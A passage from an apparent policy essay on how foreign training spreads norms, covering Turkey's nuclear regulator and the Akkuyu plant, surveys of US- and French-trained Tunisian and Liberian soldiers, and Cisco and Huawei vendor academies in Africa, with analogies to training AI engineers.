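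Much of the teaching covered how to check a safety analysis. A deterministic analysis starts from a specified accident, such as a broken pipe, and calculates whether the plant would withstand it. A probabilistic analysis follows many possible chains of failures and estimates how likely each is to damage the reactor. Rosatom's company has to submit such analyses, and a regulator that cannot repeat any of the calculations must largely trust them. NDK staff therefore practised on a model of the VVER-1200 in ATHLET, a program that simulates how heat and coolant behave in an accident. Four of them also trained on the job at IRSN and GRS.

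To learn about inspection, NDK staff visited construction sites at Flamanville in France and Hinkley Point C in Britain, and saw how outside inspectors check factories that make reactor parts. The contractor's experts then observed ten inspections that NDK carried out in Ukraine, in Russia and at Akkuyu. Few training programmes collect such evidence of what trainees do in practice, but the Commission does not report what the inspectors found or whether they stopped any work.

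The project's experts also helped NDK draft national regulations on overseeing component manufacturing and plant construction, as well as guidelines for remote inspections. Some of this would probably have happened without them. Turkey had already based most of its nuclear legislation on IAEA standards and international conventions, and as a candidate for EU membership it had its own reasons to follow European practice.

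| | Engineers for the plant | Staff of the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Russian universities, with internships at nuclear plants | Mainly French and German experts, with placements at other European regulators |
| Time | About six and a half years for each student | Courses and placements during a project of 51 months |
| What they learned to do | Run the reactor and follow its rules | Check the owner's calculations and inspect its work |
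| Employer afterwards | Rosatom's Akkuyu company | The Turkish state |
| What would show that a norm had taken hold | They report a fault even if it delays the plant | They refuse or delay a permit for a good technical reason |

An operator's training is closely tied to one supplier's reactor. The Turkish graduates would have to update much of what they know about valves, alarms and emergency procedures to work at a Canadian or South Korean plant. Inspectors learn methods that apply to any supplier, such as asking for a calculation and repeating it, so a few well-trained regulators might affect national rules more than hundreds of operators. But operators are in the control room every day, while regulators see only what they inspect or what operators report.

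The regulator also depends on its teachers, because it checks Russian calculations with French and German software. If those programs model a danger badly, both the company and the inspectors could miss it. Using two methods is still better than using one, because methods from different countries are less likely to share a mistake. The equivalent for AI would be a ministry that buys a model from one country and learns from another how to test it.

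### What the reviewers found

Seven months after the EU project ended, Turkey invited an outside review. From 5 to 16 September 2022, sixteen senior regulators from fifteen countries and three IAEA staff compared Turkey's arrangements with the agency's safety standards. They interviewed NDK's managers and staff, watched some of its work and visited Akkuyu. The IAEA reported a commitment to continuous improvement and noted that NDK's own action plan already covered some of the weaknesses the team found.

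In a recommendation directly relevant to training, the reviewers asked Turkey to develop a programme for inspecting nuclear plants during operation and commissioning (the testing and start-up between construction and normal use), with guidance for the inspectors. The EU project had concentrated on manufacturing and construction, although one of its courses also dealt with commissioning. NDK's staff had thus received help mainly for construction, the stage the plant was then in, and still needed a full inspection programme for commissioning.

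The team also wanted clearer roles for an emergency at the plant and further improvements to national regulations. It told Turkey to make sure that NDK keeps its competence when qualified staff leave. A new regulator with a few experts can lose years of training when one person resigns, and the operator of the plant it inspects may want to hire people with the same skills. Turkey was preparing many more people than the four experts who had worked at IRSN and GRS. In 2022, 132 students on government scholarships were studying at foreign universities on NDK's behalf. The students' views on safety may eventually matter more to Turkish regulation than anything the EU project taught.

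The review covered laws, staffing and procedures, so it could not show how NDK would act if a serious objection threatened the opening date. It also could not separate the effects of European training from those of IAEA advice, foreign degrees and Turkey's own reforms. The timing also limits what the EU project could have achieved, since Turkey licensed the construction of Akkuyu's first unit in 2018, soon after the project began.

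### When the exporter also runs the plant

In most reactor sales, the buyer is a power company that will operate the plant, so its engineers have a reason to question the supplier, as Imatran Voima's did at Loviisa. Akkuyu has no such buyer. Under a build-own-operate contract, Rosatom builds the plant, owns it and runs it for sixty years, with a possible extension of twenty. It also supplies the fuel, manages the waste and will dismantle the reactors. Turkey provides the site for free and has promised to buy electricity at a fixed rate for fifteen years. The agreement lets other investors hold up to 49% of the shares, but the Stimson Center reported in 2023 that a Russian company owned all of them.

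As the Stimson Center points out, this leaves Turkey with only indirect control over the plant, through its regulator, NDK. NDK has to regulate the plant and also supply much of the expert scepticism that would normally come from a buyer. According to people the Stimson Center interviewed, Russia proposed early on to license Akkuyu under Russian law. Turkey refused and took full regulatory responsibility. Had it accepted, NDK's inspectors would have had no authority to use European methods, even if they had learned them.

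The regulator, NDK, is legally independent but knows less about the reactors than Rosatom, which has their designers, has operating experience from its reactors in Russia, and trained many of the plant's Turkish engineers. If NDK doubts a test result, the people best able to explain it will often work for the company it is questioning. Bıçakcı and Gücüyener Evren warn that the build-own-operate model can undermine a host country's safety and security practices unless local partners are well trained. They also found that Turkish regulations gave little guidance on attacks that combine computer intrusion with physical sabotage, so the operator would have to fill the gaps itself.

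The plant's financing could either weaken or strengthen safety and security. Rosatom bears the financial risk of a project that is estimated to cost $20 billion and is years behind schedule, and some of the Stimson Center's interviewees feared it might put cutting costs ahead of continued spending on security. But an owner that expects to earn money from a plant for sixty years has a strong reason to avoid wrecking it. Turkey might also find it easier to be strict with a foreign company than with a power station it had paid for. Being strict becomes harder once the four reactors supply about 10% of the country's electricity, as the government expects, because closing them would hurt Turkish customers as well as Rosatom. Replacing the operator would also be difficult because no Turkish organisation has experience of running a nuclear power plant.

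The Russian-trained engineers could reduce that dependence over time. Erol Kam, a professor at Istanbul Technical University whom Gider interviewed, expects people who learn testing, operation and maintenance at Akkuyu to take their experience to Turkey's later plants. Turkey has discussed those plants with Canada, South Korea and China. Turkish graduates who now follow Russian procedures may do so out of conviction or because Rosatom employs them. If Akkuyu staff move to a plant from another supplier, researchers could see which safety habits they keep with a new employer and different equipment.

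Akkuyu's first unit has not started up. In June 2026 workers loaded 163 dummy fuel assemblies into the reactor under NDK's supervision, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu eyes first nuclear power by year-end*. Later that month Rosatom announced that construction was complete. By 19 November the company was testing the equipment at operating temperature and pressure, still with dummy fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026). After the tests NDK will inspect the unit and decide whether to permit the loading of real fuel.

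Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, has already said he hopes to load the fuel as early as December and recalled a promise to begin start-up this year. A quick permit could mean the plant was ready or the regulator had given in to pressure to meet the timetable. Outsiders could tell the difference only if NDK published what its inspectors found and what it required Rosatom to fix.

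## Officers trained by the United States and France: what surveys measured

Researchers can study the careers of earthquake and nuclear engineers who trained abroad and the rules they left behind, but there are few measurements of what these engineers came to believe. Political scientists have collected more data on the beliefs of soldiers trained abroad. The United States trained over two million foreign military personnel between 1999 and 2016, and American officials justify this partly by saying that trainees take home respect for democracy and for civilian control of the armed forces. Researchers can test that claim by surveying trainees about their views.

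### Tunisian officers and their two teachers

*Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia* (Grewal 2022) compares Tunisians trained in the United States with those trained in France. Both host countries expect soldiers to obey elected civilians, but their own officers behave differently. American officers vote at high rates, while France barred its soldiers from voting between 1872 and 1945 and still forbids them to join political parties. 70% of American defence secretaries since the Second World War had been commissioned officers, compared with 23% of French defence ministers.

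Tunisia modelled its armed forces on France's. Its soldiers could not vote and its defence ministers were civilians. After the 2011 revolution both customs came into question, so officers were likely to have opinions about them.

In autumn 2016 Grewal surveyed 72 of the 174 members of an association of retired officers. Almost all were colonels or one rank higher. Thirty-nine had trained in the United States (eight of them in France as well), another 32 in France and one in Turkey. In summer 2018 he used Facebook advertisements to reach younger people and found 253 who said they were serving or had served. Of these, 28 had trained in the United States, 19 in France and 187 only at home. Respondents answered on five-point scales, and Grewal adjusted the comparison for rank, sex, region and political views.

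| Survey | Statement | Share of all respondents in favour | US-trained minus French-trained, in points (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Soldiers and officers should have the right to vote | 17% | 0.71 (0.04 to 1.38) |
| 2016 | The defence minister should be a retired officer | 4% | 0.73 (0.23 to 1.22) |
| 2018 | It is appropriate for someone in the military to vote | 32% | 1.17 (0.03 to 2.31) |
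| 2018 | The president should be a retired officer | 36% | 1.11 (0.14 to 2.08) |

A one-point gap is the difference between "disagree" and "neutral". The ranges are wide, and both voting results come close to zero, but two quite different samples showed the same pattern. American training was associated more with weaker opposition than with enthusiasm. Only 4% of the retired officers wanted one of their own as defence minister, so nearly all the US-trained ones must have withheld their support too.

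The 2018 answers on voting also leave some doubt about what was specific to American training. The thirteen respondents who had trained in other Western democracies scored about a point above the French-trained too, although with so few people this could be chance. Respondents who had never trained abroad did not differ significantly from the French-trained, perhaps because France reinforced what Tunisia already taught.

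### How the officers got their places

Grewal's interviews suggest that most officers did not choose where they trained, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because officers interested in politics chose America. The armed forces sent them wherever a place was open in their specialty. The best graduates of Tunisia's war college, usually seven a year, could pick a country. Officers who had a choice said they based it on the languages they spoke. A few also mentioned that they could buy a car in Germany or Turkey, but none mentioned how the host country's army dealt with politicians.

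Grewal also asked three questions on which the United States and France are alike: whether Tunisia should have a single chief of staff for all its forces, whether parliament should have a military adviser, and whether democracy suited the country. US-trained and French-trained respondents gave similar answers in both surveys. If ambitious officers had tended to train in the United States, they would probably have wanted more military influence here too.

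This is better evidence than exists for most training programmes, but Grewal did not survey the same officers before they left. Officers who spoke English may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Some of the retired officers had also taken their courses decades earlier.

### Lessons from outside the classroom

One retired Tunisian officer recalled that the Americans around him could vote for either party. His course had not taught him that soldiers should vote, but he said he came home wanting Tunisia to be like the United States. Another officer, trained in France, had followed a French debate about whether officers could form unions. France decided against it for fear of dividing the army, and he applied the same reasoning to voting by soldiers.

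Officers could keep learning after they went home. Mustapha Saheb Ettabaa trained in the United States in the 1980s and later led a group of retired officers who founded a political party. When Grewal asked him in 2019 whether he would serve as defence minister, he said yes and pointed to the retired generals in President Trump's team.

The surveys cannot separate what the officers saw from what their teachers told them. People can be wrong about where their opinions came from, and American courses increasingly include sessions on relations between soldiers and politicians, which may well mention voting. Still, the interviews show that a trainee can come home with a norm that was not in the syllabus, including one the host country's own scholars consider unhealthy.

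None of this shows that training changed Tunisian law. In 2017, parliament gave soldiers a vote in municipal elections as part of the country's move to democracy, and few of the senior officers Grewal had surveyed wanted soldiers to vote.

### When two taught norms conflict

American trainers teach foreign soldiers to obey civilian leaders and to respect human rights. Soldiers cannot do both when a president orders them to attack a crowd. In 1979, after eighteen years of American training, Liberian soldiers obeyed such an order during protests over the price of rice. More than forty people died, and anger at the order contributed to a coup the next year.

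*Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022) tested how soldiers in the Armed Forces of Liberia respond to this kind of conflict. The United States rebuilt the force after the civil war ended in 2003. An earlier version of the paper, *Mixed Messages* (Joyce 2021), describes the design in detail. In December 2017 a survey firm questioned 270 soldiers, about 15% of the force, drawn at random from unit rosters across the country. Just under half, also chosen at random, heard a story in which a tariff increase leads to strikes and street protests. The police are coping, but the president orders the army to stop the protests, and the commander refuses. Liberian commanders had helped write the story and considered the order plainly illegal.

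These soldiers then chose whether to call the order illegal, call it legal, or say that it didn't matter as long as the military followed its commander and stuck together. The other soldiers heard no story and answered a similar question about peacekeeping. Everyone then rated, on a four-point scale, whether the military should put the security of the people above the security of the government.

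Hearing the story lowered support for putting the people first by nearly a quarter of a point, contrary to American policy's assumption that well-trained soldiers will do so. It also doubled the share of respondents who chose the answer about sticking together, or its equivalent in the peacekeeping question. Support for democracy did not change significantly.

Among the soldiers who heard no story, those with more American training were more willing to put the people first, which suggests the teaching had worked. But hearing the story significantly reduced that willingness among US-trained soldiers and made them more likely to favour cohesion. Joyce argues that training builds loyalty to the unit and the army as well as respect for rights, and that when these norms clash, soldiers fall back on loyalty, which also serves their interests. The Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons*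 concludes that a more cohesive army may just be better at committing abuses or launching coups.

The comparison by training is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because American training, unlike exposure to the story, was not randomly assigned. The US-trained soldiers had also served longest and were more likely to hold command, and only 49 of the 270 soldiers had no American training. The doubling should be treated cautiously too, because the two groups answered differently worded questions. Soldiers were also judging a fictional commander, not facing a crowd themselves.

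Joyce also found that the trainers avoided the problem. American officers called it a "third rail", and a defence official described the advice on illegal orders as "54 different answers". Joyce recommends that trainers say openly which norm comes first, but notes that the US government may not always want a friendly government's army to side with the protesters.

The teaching was poorly sustained. American contractors gave the first recruits three weeks on the laws of war, human rights and civilian control, then cut the course to save money. Liberians later took over the training with few resources. When an American team came to help design new courses in 2017, it found one working computer on the training base and no trace of the old curriculum.

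### Coups

Surveys record officers' opinions but not whether they attempt coups. A 2017 study by the political scientists Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley covered 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. They focused on International Military Education and Training (IMET), an American programme that explicitly teaches human rights and civilian control. Officers attempted a coup in 2.7% of cases where a country had received no IMET training and in 5.3% where it had received some. The risk still roughly doubled after they allowed for wealth, past coups and other differences.

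Savage and Caverley argued that training gives officers skills, prestige and contacts, which a government cannot take back or use to protect itself, as it can with money. By their argument, a trainee may absorb the norm of civilian control and still become better able to break it.

IMET is one of 34 American training programmes. According to PRI (2022), the 2017 study argued that if graduates of a programme devoted to good norms staged coups, graduates of the others surely would too. *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022) tested this with data on all the programmes. It found no relationship between training as a whole and coups, though the link with IMET and a related counterterrorism programme remained, according to Grewal's review of the research.

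The two results can both be right. IMET selects mostly officers, partly for their leadership potential, so its graduates are unusually well placed to seize power, whatever they learned. Individual cases cannot settle whether the training itself makes coups more likely. Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, noted that US-trained officers in Mali had launched two coups in eight years, but still considered the question open.

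### Course content and lasting contacts

Later research has examined what soldiers learn abroad rather than whether they train there. In *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, Scharpf and Savage (2025) analysed 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the US Army trained Latin American soldiers. Courses on fighting insurgents at home increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses on conventional war stabilised civilian control.

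In *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, Romero and Martin studied what the school's graduates did as commanders. From how armies assigned them to posts, they estimated that these commanders increased operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, and made no gains against armed groups. The school's declassified manuals blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population, but they never explicitly instructed officers to target civilians, so a check for forbidden instructions alone would have missed the danger.

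Training can also create contacts that officers use years later. In *From Training to Influence* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Kalin and Martínez Machain asked 184 Turkish officers to imagine commanding a unit on the Syrian border and receiving an informal request from another officer, randomly described as either American or simply "foreign". Among those who had trained in the United States, 19 of 31 were likely to grant the American's request, compared with 6 of 28 for the unspecified foreigner. Among the rest, nationality made almost no difference: 4 of 53 were likely to grant the American's request and 5 of 72 the foreigner's.

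US-trained officers were also more willing to ask an American for a favour. Both effects were clear only among officers who had trained for more than a year, whereas Grewal found that time abroad made no difference to his officers' opinions. Friendship may take longer to form than a view about voting. The Turkish sample was mostly retired officers recruited through acquaintances, which could over-represent people with wide networks.

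### From soldiers to engineers

Grewal's method would suit AI engineers. Researchers could compare engineers from one country who had trained with two exporters, and ask them about safety practices on which the exporters differ and others on which they agree. If the two groups' answers differed only on the first set, that would suggest the training mattered. But selection would be harder to rule out, because engineers usually choose their own courses, while most of the Tunisian officers went where their superiors sent them.

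Engineers on placements probably learn by observation too, though what they learn may vary more than it did for soldiers. The Tunisians who trained in the United States all saw the same armed forces, but two engineers at rival companies could come home with opposite ideas of normal practice.

The norms taught to AI engineers can also conflict. Engineers may be taught to respect a client's confidentiality and to report dangerous faults, without being taught what to do when the client wants a fault kept quiet. The Liberian result is a reason to ask trainees directly what they would do in that case, because their agreement with each rule separately would reveal little about which one they would follow.

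It is much less certain that engineers would also protect their organization. The Liberian army had no formal way for soldiers to leave, so those who wanted to go had to desert. An engineer can resign, and one who expects to change jobs in two years has less reason to protect her employer, though she may still need the salary or a good reference. If she resigns over a skipped test, her next employer may gain a careful engineer, but the one she left loses the person who objected.

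Unlike soldiers, engineers also have no common commander who can order them all to follow a norm. An engineer who believes in testing has to persuade each new employer to do it, unless a customer or the law requires it.

Savage and Caverley's point about skill also applies to engineering, although nothing in engineering corresponds closely to a coup. Someone who has learned to find requests that make a model assist with fraud can use that skill to fix the model or to commit fraud.

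## Cisco and Huawei academies in North Africa, Kenya and Nigeria

The American company Cisco and the Chinese company Huawei make routers and switches that carry internet traffic, and both train students abroad to install and run them. These students resemble future AI engineers more than army officers do, because most pick a course hoping to get a job. Some already study AI with the two companies. Huawei added 13 AI courses in 2025, and Cisco's *Learning and Digital Skills* reports more than 450,000 people on its courses in AI and data science.

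### From the classroom to a job

A vendor academy usually begins with an agreement between the company and a university or ministry. The company provides course materials, trains the teachers and sometimes equips a laboratory. Cisco gives its curriculum free to eligible educational organisations and counted 31,300 instructors at 12,200 academies in its 2025 financial year. After the course, students can take an exam for a vendor certification, a credential the company issues for skill with its products or field. They generally pay the fee themselves. Those who pass look for work with mobile operators, equipment makers or other businesses that use the vendor's products.

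Some graduates become channel partners, independent engineers who sell and install a vendor's equipment for clients such as banks and government departments. An academy can therefore bring in sales years after a course ends. In *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa*, Tugendhat (2020) quotes a Huawei spokesperson saying that the company trains students "in the hope that they might become future customers, much like Cisco".

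*Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (El Kadi, 2025) describes Huawei's training programmes in Algeria and Egypt. Huawei formalised a partnership with Algeria's higher education ministry in 2021 and opened five laboratories at major universities and institutes, where certified Huawei instructors teach students and train other instructors. Huawei says more than 3,000 young Algerians take its courses each year. In Egypt, it has run academies since 2013. In 2019, Huawei and three ministries began a larger scheme, the ICT Talent Bank, which aimed to create 100 academies and certify 4,000 people.

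Cisco is also expanding in Egypt, where the National Telecommunication Institute agreed in 2026 that Cisco would train and certify 3,000 instructors, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt partners with Cisco on AI infrastructure and skills training*. A teacher may use a vendor's materials for years with students who never deal with the company directly.

### Counting the students

*Cisco equips 600K youth with digital skills* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Cisco's academies have reached 28.6 million people in 195 countries since 1997. Huawei claims 1.8 million students at more than 3,500 colleges and universities in over 110 countries. By one count, all of Africa had about 200 Huawei academies and 15,000 students by 2024, which is hard at first to reconcile with Huawei's global figures.

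This is partly because most of Huawei's students are elsewhere. Huawei says its academies in the Asia-Pacific region have trained about 160,000 people in 18 countries, which is less than a tenth of the global total. China probably accounts for a large share of the rest. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that sub-Saharan Africa had 478 academies, more than any other region outside China. That is more than double the count of 200 for the whole continent, so the number must depend heavily on the date or on what qualifies as an academy.

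Huawei also counts different kinds of training together. At a conference in 2024, it announced that it had trained over 120,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa in 26 months, according to The Standard's *Huawei eyes 150,000 new talent from Sub-Saharan Africa by 2027*. The programme included certification courses, training for government staff and skills competitions, according to the same article. A student who entered a competition may therefore count towards the 120,000 without having attended an academy.

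Huawei once reported training 12,000 African students a year, according to SAIS-CARI (2016), a research programme on China and Africa. This older claim seems to describe yet another group. Huawei then had seven training centres on the continent, which mainly taught customers and business partners. Tugendhat heard that the Nairobi centre had trained roughly 1,000 people in 2017, but this was an estimate because staff kept no digital records of trainees. Eight centres of that size would train 8,000 people a year, so the older claim is possible only if other centres were larger or Huawei also counted other courses.

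The fairest comparison between the companies is in Kenya. Huawei's academies there trained more than 12,000 young people in ten years, according to Xinhua's *Huawei promotes market-ready digital skills for Kenyan youth* (2026). Cisco had already trained 104,978 Kenyans and 411,194 Nigerians by 2022, according to Engineering News (2022). Cisco says its Nigerian total had passed one million by July 2026. All these figures are for people who took a course, and far fewer will have passed an exam.

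### Cheap exams in Algeria and Egypt

El Kadi interviewed 107 people between October 2021 and July 2024. They included 25 current or former employees of Huawei and ZTE (a smaller, partly state-owned Chinese rival), 18 of the companies' suppliers, subcontractors and customers, and 16 students and instructors from their training programmes. El Kadi had once worked in Huawei's Algiers office and found the first interviewees through industry contacts. This gave access to people who might not have talked to a stranger, though engineers who had left the field were probably harder to reach. El Kadi also interviewed staff at Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco, which helps distinguish the Chinese companies' habits from those of the whole industry.

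Huawei entered the market after employers had already come to trust Cisco's certificates, and it competed on price. Engineers told El Kadi that Cisco's exams cost between $200 and $600 and Huawei's between $100 and $500. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huawei waived its fees, while Cisco halved its own. Many of the students El Kadi interviewed chose Huawei. The company also gave costly simulation equipment to universities where many students earned its certificates each year, so departments had a reason to recommend the certificates.

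The head of one Algerian department said that vendor certificates were recommended electives and that Algerian curricula did not rely on a single company's system, so as not to create dependence. But a free exam is attractive to students regardless of curriculum policy.

Cisco and Huawei teach many of the same tasks, such as setting up a network, routing its traffic and keeping intruders out, but their equipment runs different operating systems with incompatible commands. To inspect a router's settings, for example, an engineer types a command beginning with "show" on a Cisco machine and "display" on a Huawei one. Because there are many such differences, an engineer who has practised on one system works slowly and makes mistakes on the other.

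An experienced engineer can evidently change systems if somebody pays for the course. A channel partner and two lecturers told Tugendhat that Huawei could retrain Cisco engineers because the two companies' technologies were so similar. Huawei subsidised the retraining and discounted the exams. Switching is harder for a ministry, which has to retrain a whole department and replace its equipment.

An Algerian student who interned twice at the same state-owned company saw equipment from several vendors in the first year of study and mostly Huawei equipment by the final year. Training may have contributed to the shift, since engineers tend to recommend what they know. But Huawei also offered low prices and help with finance. In 2018 it helped Telecom Egypt secure a $200 million loan for its 4G network. In 2024 Algeria's president ordered that Huawei be given a government data centre contract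 without an open tender. El Kadi doesn't report that certified engineers influenced either decision.

### What customers and subcontractors learned

Companies that bought the equipment often learned less than they had paid for. In Algeria and Egypt, mobile operators' contracts with foreign suppliers require the supplier to teach the operator how to run and maintain the network, but local engineers at Huawei and ZTE said they deliberately kept the details to a minimum. A ZTE engineer in Algiers guessed that customers received 50 or 60% of the information, and said ZTE wanted them to keep needing its maintenance services. Customers also complained that the user guide often came only in Mandarin.

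Withholding information in this way affects safety as well as profits. An operator that only partly understands its network has to ask the supplier whether a fault or security flaw is serious, much as Turkey's nuclear regulator may have to ask Rosatom about a doubtful test result.

Subcontractors, the local firms that put up antennas and lay cables, said that health and safety took up most of their training. The rest covered how to install, maintain and repair a particular company's equipment, and they felt they could have learned more than they were taught. Their experience with Western suppliers was much the same.

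These health and safety lessons are the clearest example of a vendor teaching a safety norm, and the vendor has a commercial reason to do so. A Huawei spokesperson told Tugendhat that Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, had sometimes tried to hire subcontractors directly. After a death in 2017, Safaricom became more cautious about bypassing Huawei. The norm protects the person working on the tower, but it does not cover what she should do if the camera she is installing will be used to follow a journalist.

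An AI course could have the same limitation. It could teach engineers real safety practices, such as protecting passwords and backing up data, without asking them to consider whether a model could help someone commit a crime.

### Huawei's centres in Kenya and Nigeria

Tugendhat visited Kenya and Nigeria in June and July 2018 and carried out 41 interviews with lecturers, students, officials, staff of Huawei and its competitors, and others. By then Huawei had eight training centres in Africa, including one in Nairobi and one in Abuja.

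| Trainees | Who they were | What they learned | Huawei's reason for teaching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Employees of mobile operators | The basics of the equipment, usually in one to three weeks | Operators need some training to use what they buy |
| Subcontractors | Staff of small local firms | Installation, fault-finding, health and safety | They do much of the maintenance that operators pay Huawei for |
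| Channel partners | Independent engineers, many of whom already sold Cisco products | How to sell and install Huawei's alternatives | They can introduce Huawei to their existing clients |

The Nairobi centre had four lecturers, all Kenyan. Huawei periodically sent them to its Shenzhen campus for up to two months to learn about new products. They worked as an extension of the sales team and gave priority to subcontractors and channel partners. A lecturer at an independent institute said that "training is not really Huawei's calling", because the company made more money from equipment.

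Huawei's efforts at universities had mixed results. It opened a laboratory at Strathmore University in Nairobi in 2013, but a technician there told Tugendhat that it had operated for barely more than a year. In 2018 the university was using the room for IT support, though the walls and chairs still carried Huawei's branding. A second laboratory, at the University of Nairobi, was closed when he visited. None of the universities he visited in either country offered courses leading to Huawei certificates, and most employers still preferred Cisco's. An agreement to open an academy, or even a branded room, is therefore weak evidence that anyone is learning there.

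Huawei sent a questionnaire to people who had attended its short programmes, and 51 replied. Most found the courses useful, and 30% said they had carried out a project with the skills they learned. Tugendhat had no control over the mailing list and could not tell how Huawei had chosen it, so the replies cannot be treated as representative of all trainees.

After follow-up phone interviews that continued until 2021, Tugendhat concluded in a later journal article that Huawei's investments did not transfer significant knowledge that could help either country's telecommunications industry advance. The obstacles were partly domestic, but Huawei, like other foreign suppliers, also limited what it would share with local employees.

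Engineers can still take what they know into government. Of 65 people who left Huawei Kenya in 2016, 30 went to work for the government, according to the company. John Tanui, who had risen from junior employee to deputy chief executive, left in 2015 to lead Konza Technopolis, the state's planned technology city. In Algeria and Egypt, by contrast, about 80% of the local staff whom El Kadi interviewed at Huawei and ZTE said they would leave for another foreign company or a job abroad.

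Vendors also teach serving officials. In 2019 Huawei trained 1,000 Nigerian civil servants from more than 100 ministries, departments and agencies at its Abuja centre. The company also runs cybersecurity and AI courses for public employees in Kenya, according to Xinhua. ITWeb's *Huawei SA, labour dept sign AI skills deal* (2026) reported in December that South Africa's labour department had signed a two-year agreement with Huawei to train senior civil servants and the public in AI.

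American vendors have similar ties. Cisco calls Nigeria's information technology agency the "primary facilitator and regulatory partner" of its academies there, and in July 2026 it gave the agency a plaque in thanks. The agency may find it awkward to criticise Cisco later, even if none of its staff have changed their views.

### Habits and opinions

El Kadi and Tugendhat both show that vendor training gives people practical habits. Engineers learn a company's commands, troubleshooting methods and product range, and they have some reason to recommend equipment they can already run. If enough engineers and employers settle on the same equipment, the vendor's methods become a de facto standard, followed because it is common rather than required. The equipment's default settings can then affect safety, for example if it logs users' activity unless an engineer turns logging off.

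The evidence for product loyalty is weaker than the evidence for habits. Students chose Huawei's exams when the exams were free, which suggests that they cared more about getting a certificate than about getting it from Huawei. Channel partners in Nairobi sold both Cisco and Huawei products. Some distrusted Huawei because they had heard of it bypassing a partner to deal directly with the partner's client.

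Neither researcher measured whether trainees changed their views of surveillance, privacy or acceptable risk. A certified engineer knows how to block a website but could hold any opinion about when a government should do so. Most trainees also had little chance to see how a vendor makes decisions about these issues. Engineers in Kenya and Nigeria said that Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia did their research and development in their home countries and left local staff with sales, installation and repairs. In Algeria and Egypt, Chinese nationals held the top posts at Huawei and ZTE, while local people ran the offices of Ericsson, Cisco and Nokia.

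Seeds for the Future is the Huawei programme most likely to change opinions, if any does. It takes top students to the company's Shenzhen headquarters to see new technology and learn about Chinese culture. Any study of its effects would face a serious problem of selection bias, because students compete for places and those already interested in China may be keener to apply.

The pandemic fee waiver would make a better test. For a time, students had a strong financial reason to take Huawei's exam instead of Cisco's, whatever they thought of China or the United States. Researchers could survey people who studied in the same departments just before and during the waiver, and compare their views on monitoring users, storing their data and reporting security flaws. The pandemic changed students' lives in other ways, so a department that offered only Cisco courses throughout would be a useful comparison.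 The study might well find no effect, since an exam on routers has little political content, which makes it important to know what AI vendors put in their own exams.

### The dispute over "digital authoritarianism"

Several writers at American and other Western think tanks argue that China uses its technology companies to spread "digital authoritarianism", meaning government use of digital tools to watch, censor and control people. According to El Kadi, Hillman's book *The Digital Silk Road* (2021) describes a unified "China Inc." that exports Beijing's model of the internet with little local resistance. If that were right, academies would be a natural place to pass on the model.

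El Kadi found that the Algerian and Egyptian governments' plans influenced Huawei's actions more than Beijing's political priorities did. Algeria banned mobile phone imports in 2018, and Huawei responded by opening a factory there the next year. Egypt wanted to become a regional centre for digital business, and Huawei opened a laboratory in Cairo to develop applications with local firms. It also presented its training as support for Egypt's national technology strategy. The number of academies ZTE runs is further evidence against a plan directed from Beijing. The Chinese state partly owns ZTE, so one would expect ZTE to run the most academies if the state wanted to use them to spread its politics, but ZTE has far fewer than Huawei.

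In a 2019 book, Iginio Gagliardone compared two African democracies, Kenya and Ghana, with two autocracies, Ethiopia and Rwanda, and found that Chinese companies helped build a more open or more closed internet depending on the government they worked for. A 2021 article by Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz proposed three ways in which Chinese practices spread without Beijing imposing them: governments copy them voluntarily, Chinese companies take part in bodies that set technical standards, and Chinese infrastructure affects how a country's digital economy develops. Training is not one of the three, although engineers who can run Chinese equipment make that equipment easier to install.

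Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law is an example of voluntary copying. El Kadi writes that it drew on Chinese practice and curtailed citizens' rights in the name of national security. Egyptian authorities have also reportedly blocked hundreds of websites in recent years, mostly news outlets. A Chinese norm did reach national law, but Egypt's rulers had their own reasons to want more control of the internet, and nothing connects the law to anyone who had attended a Huawei academy.

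El Kadi's argument has limits. Officials and company managers both have reason to say the host government made the decisions, because that makes the officials look independent and the company look harmless. A supplier that adapts to whatever its customer wants will also help a government that wants surveillance. Local demand may explain why the technology arrived, but it doesn't make the technology less dangerous to the people under surveillance.

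Equipment and on-the-job help may also matter more than courses. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2022) examines whether Huawei's technology lets African governments expand surveillance and target dissidents more precisely. A government could use the technology this way even if its engineers disliked the work. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped African governments spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this. If the report was accurate, officials learned the practice by working with Huawei's staff, and a study of syllabuses alone would have missed it.

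### A Chinese company that learned from Kenyans

Norms can also pass from trainees to trainers. *National Champions as ‘Learning Institutions’* (Wang, 2022) describes how this happened to AVIC International, a Chinese state-owned company that sold machine tools to Kenyan vocational colleges and taught their staff to use them.

By 2014 many of the machines were barely used. Some colleges lacked stable electricity, and teachers who had spent weeks training in China still couldn't operate the equipment well enough to teach with it. AVIC hoped for a Chinese state loan to pay for a second phase, so it needed to show that the project had succeeded. Meanwhile, AVIC's headquarters set aside one million yuan, then about $160,000, for scholarships for African students.

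The project manager, whom Wang calls Mr Li, objected in a message to headquarters that Kenya's education ministry would have to distribute the money and that scholarships there tended to go to officials' relatives. He discussed alternatives with a ministry official, Shikoli Isalambo Benard, during a seven-hour drive to a college. Benard suggested a contest that would put the idle machines to use, and he drafted the first outline. Li also borrowed ideas from a Japanese aid project at a vocational institute in Uganda, where students gained experience by repairing the aid agency's vehicles.

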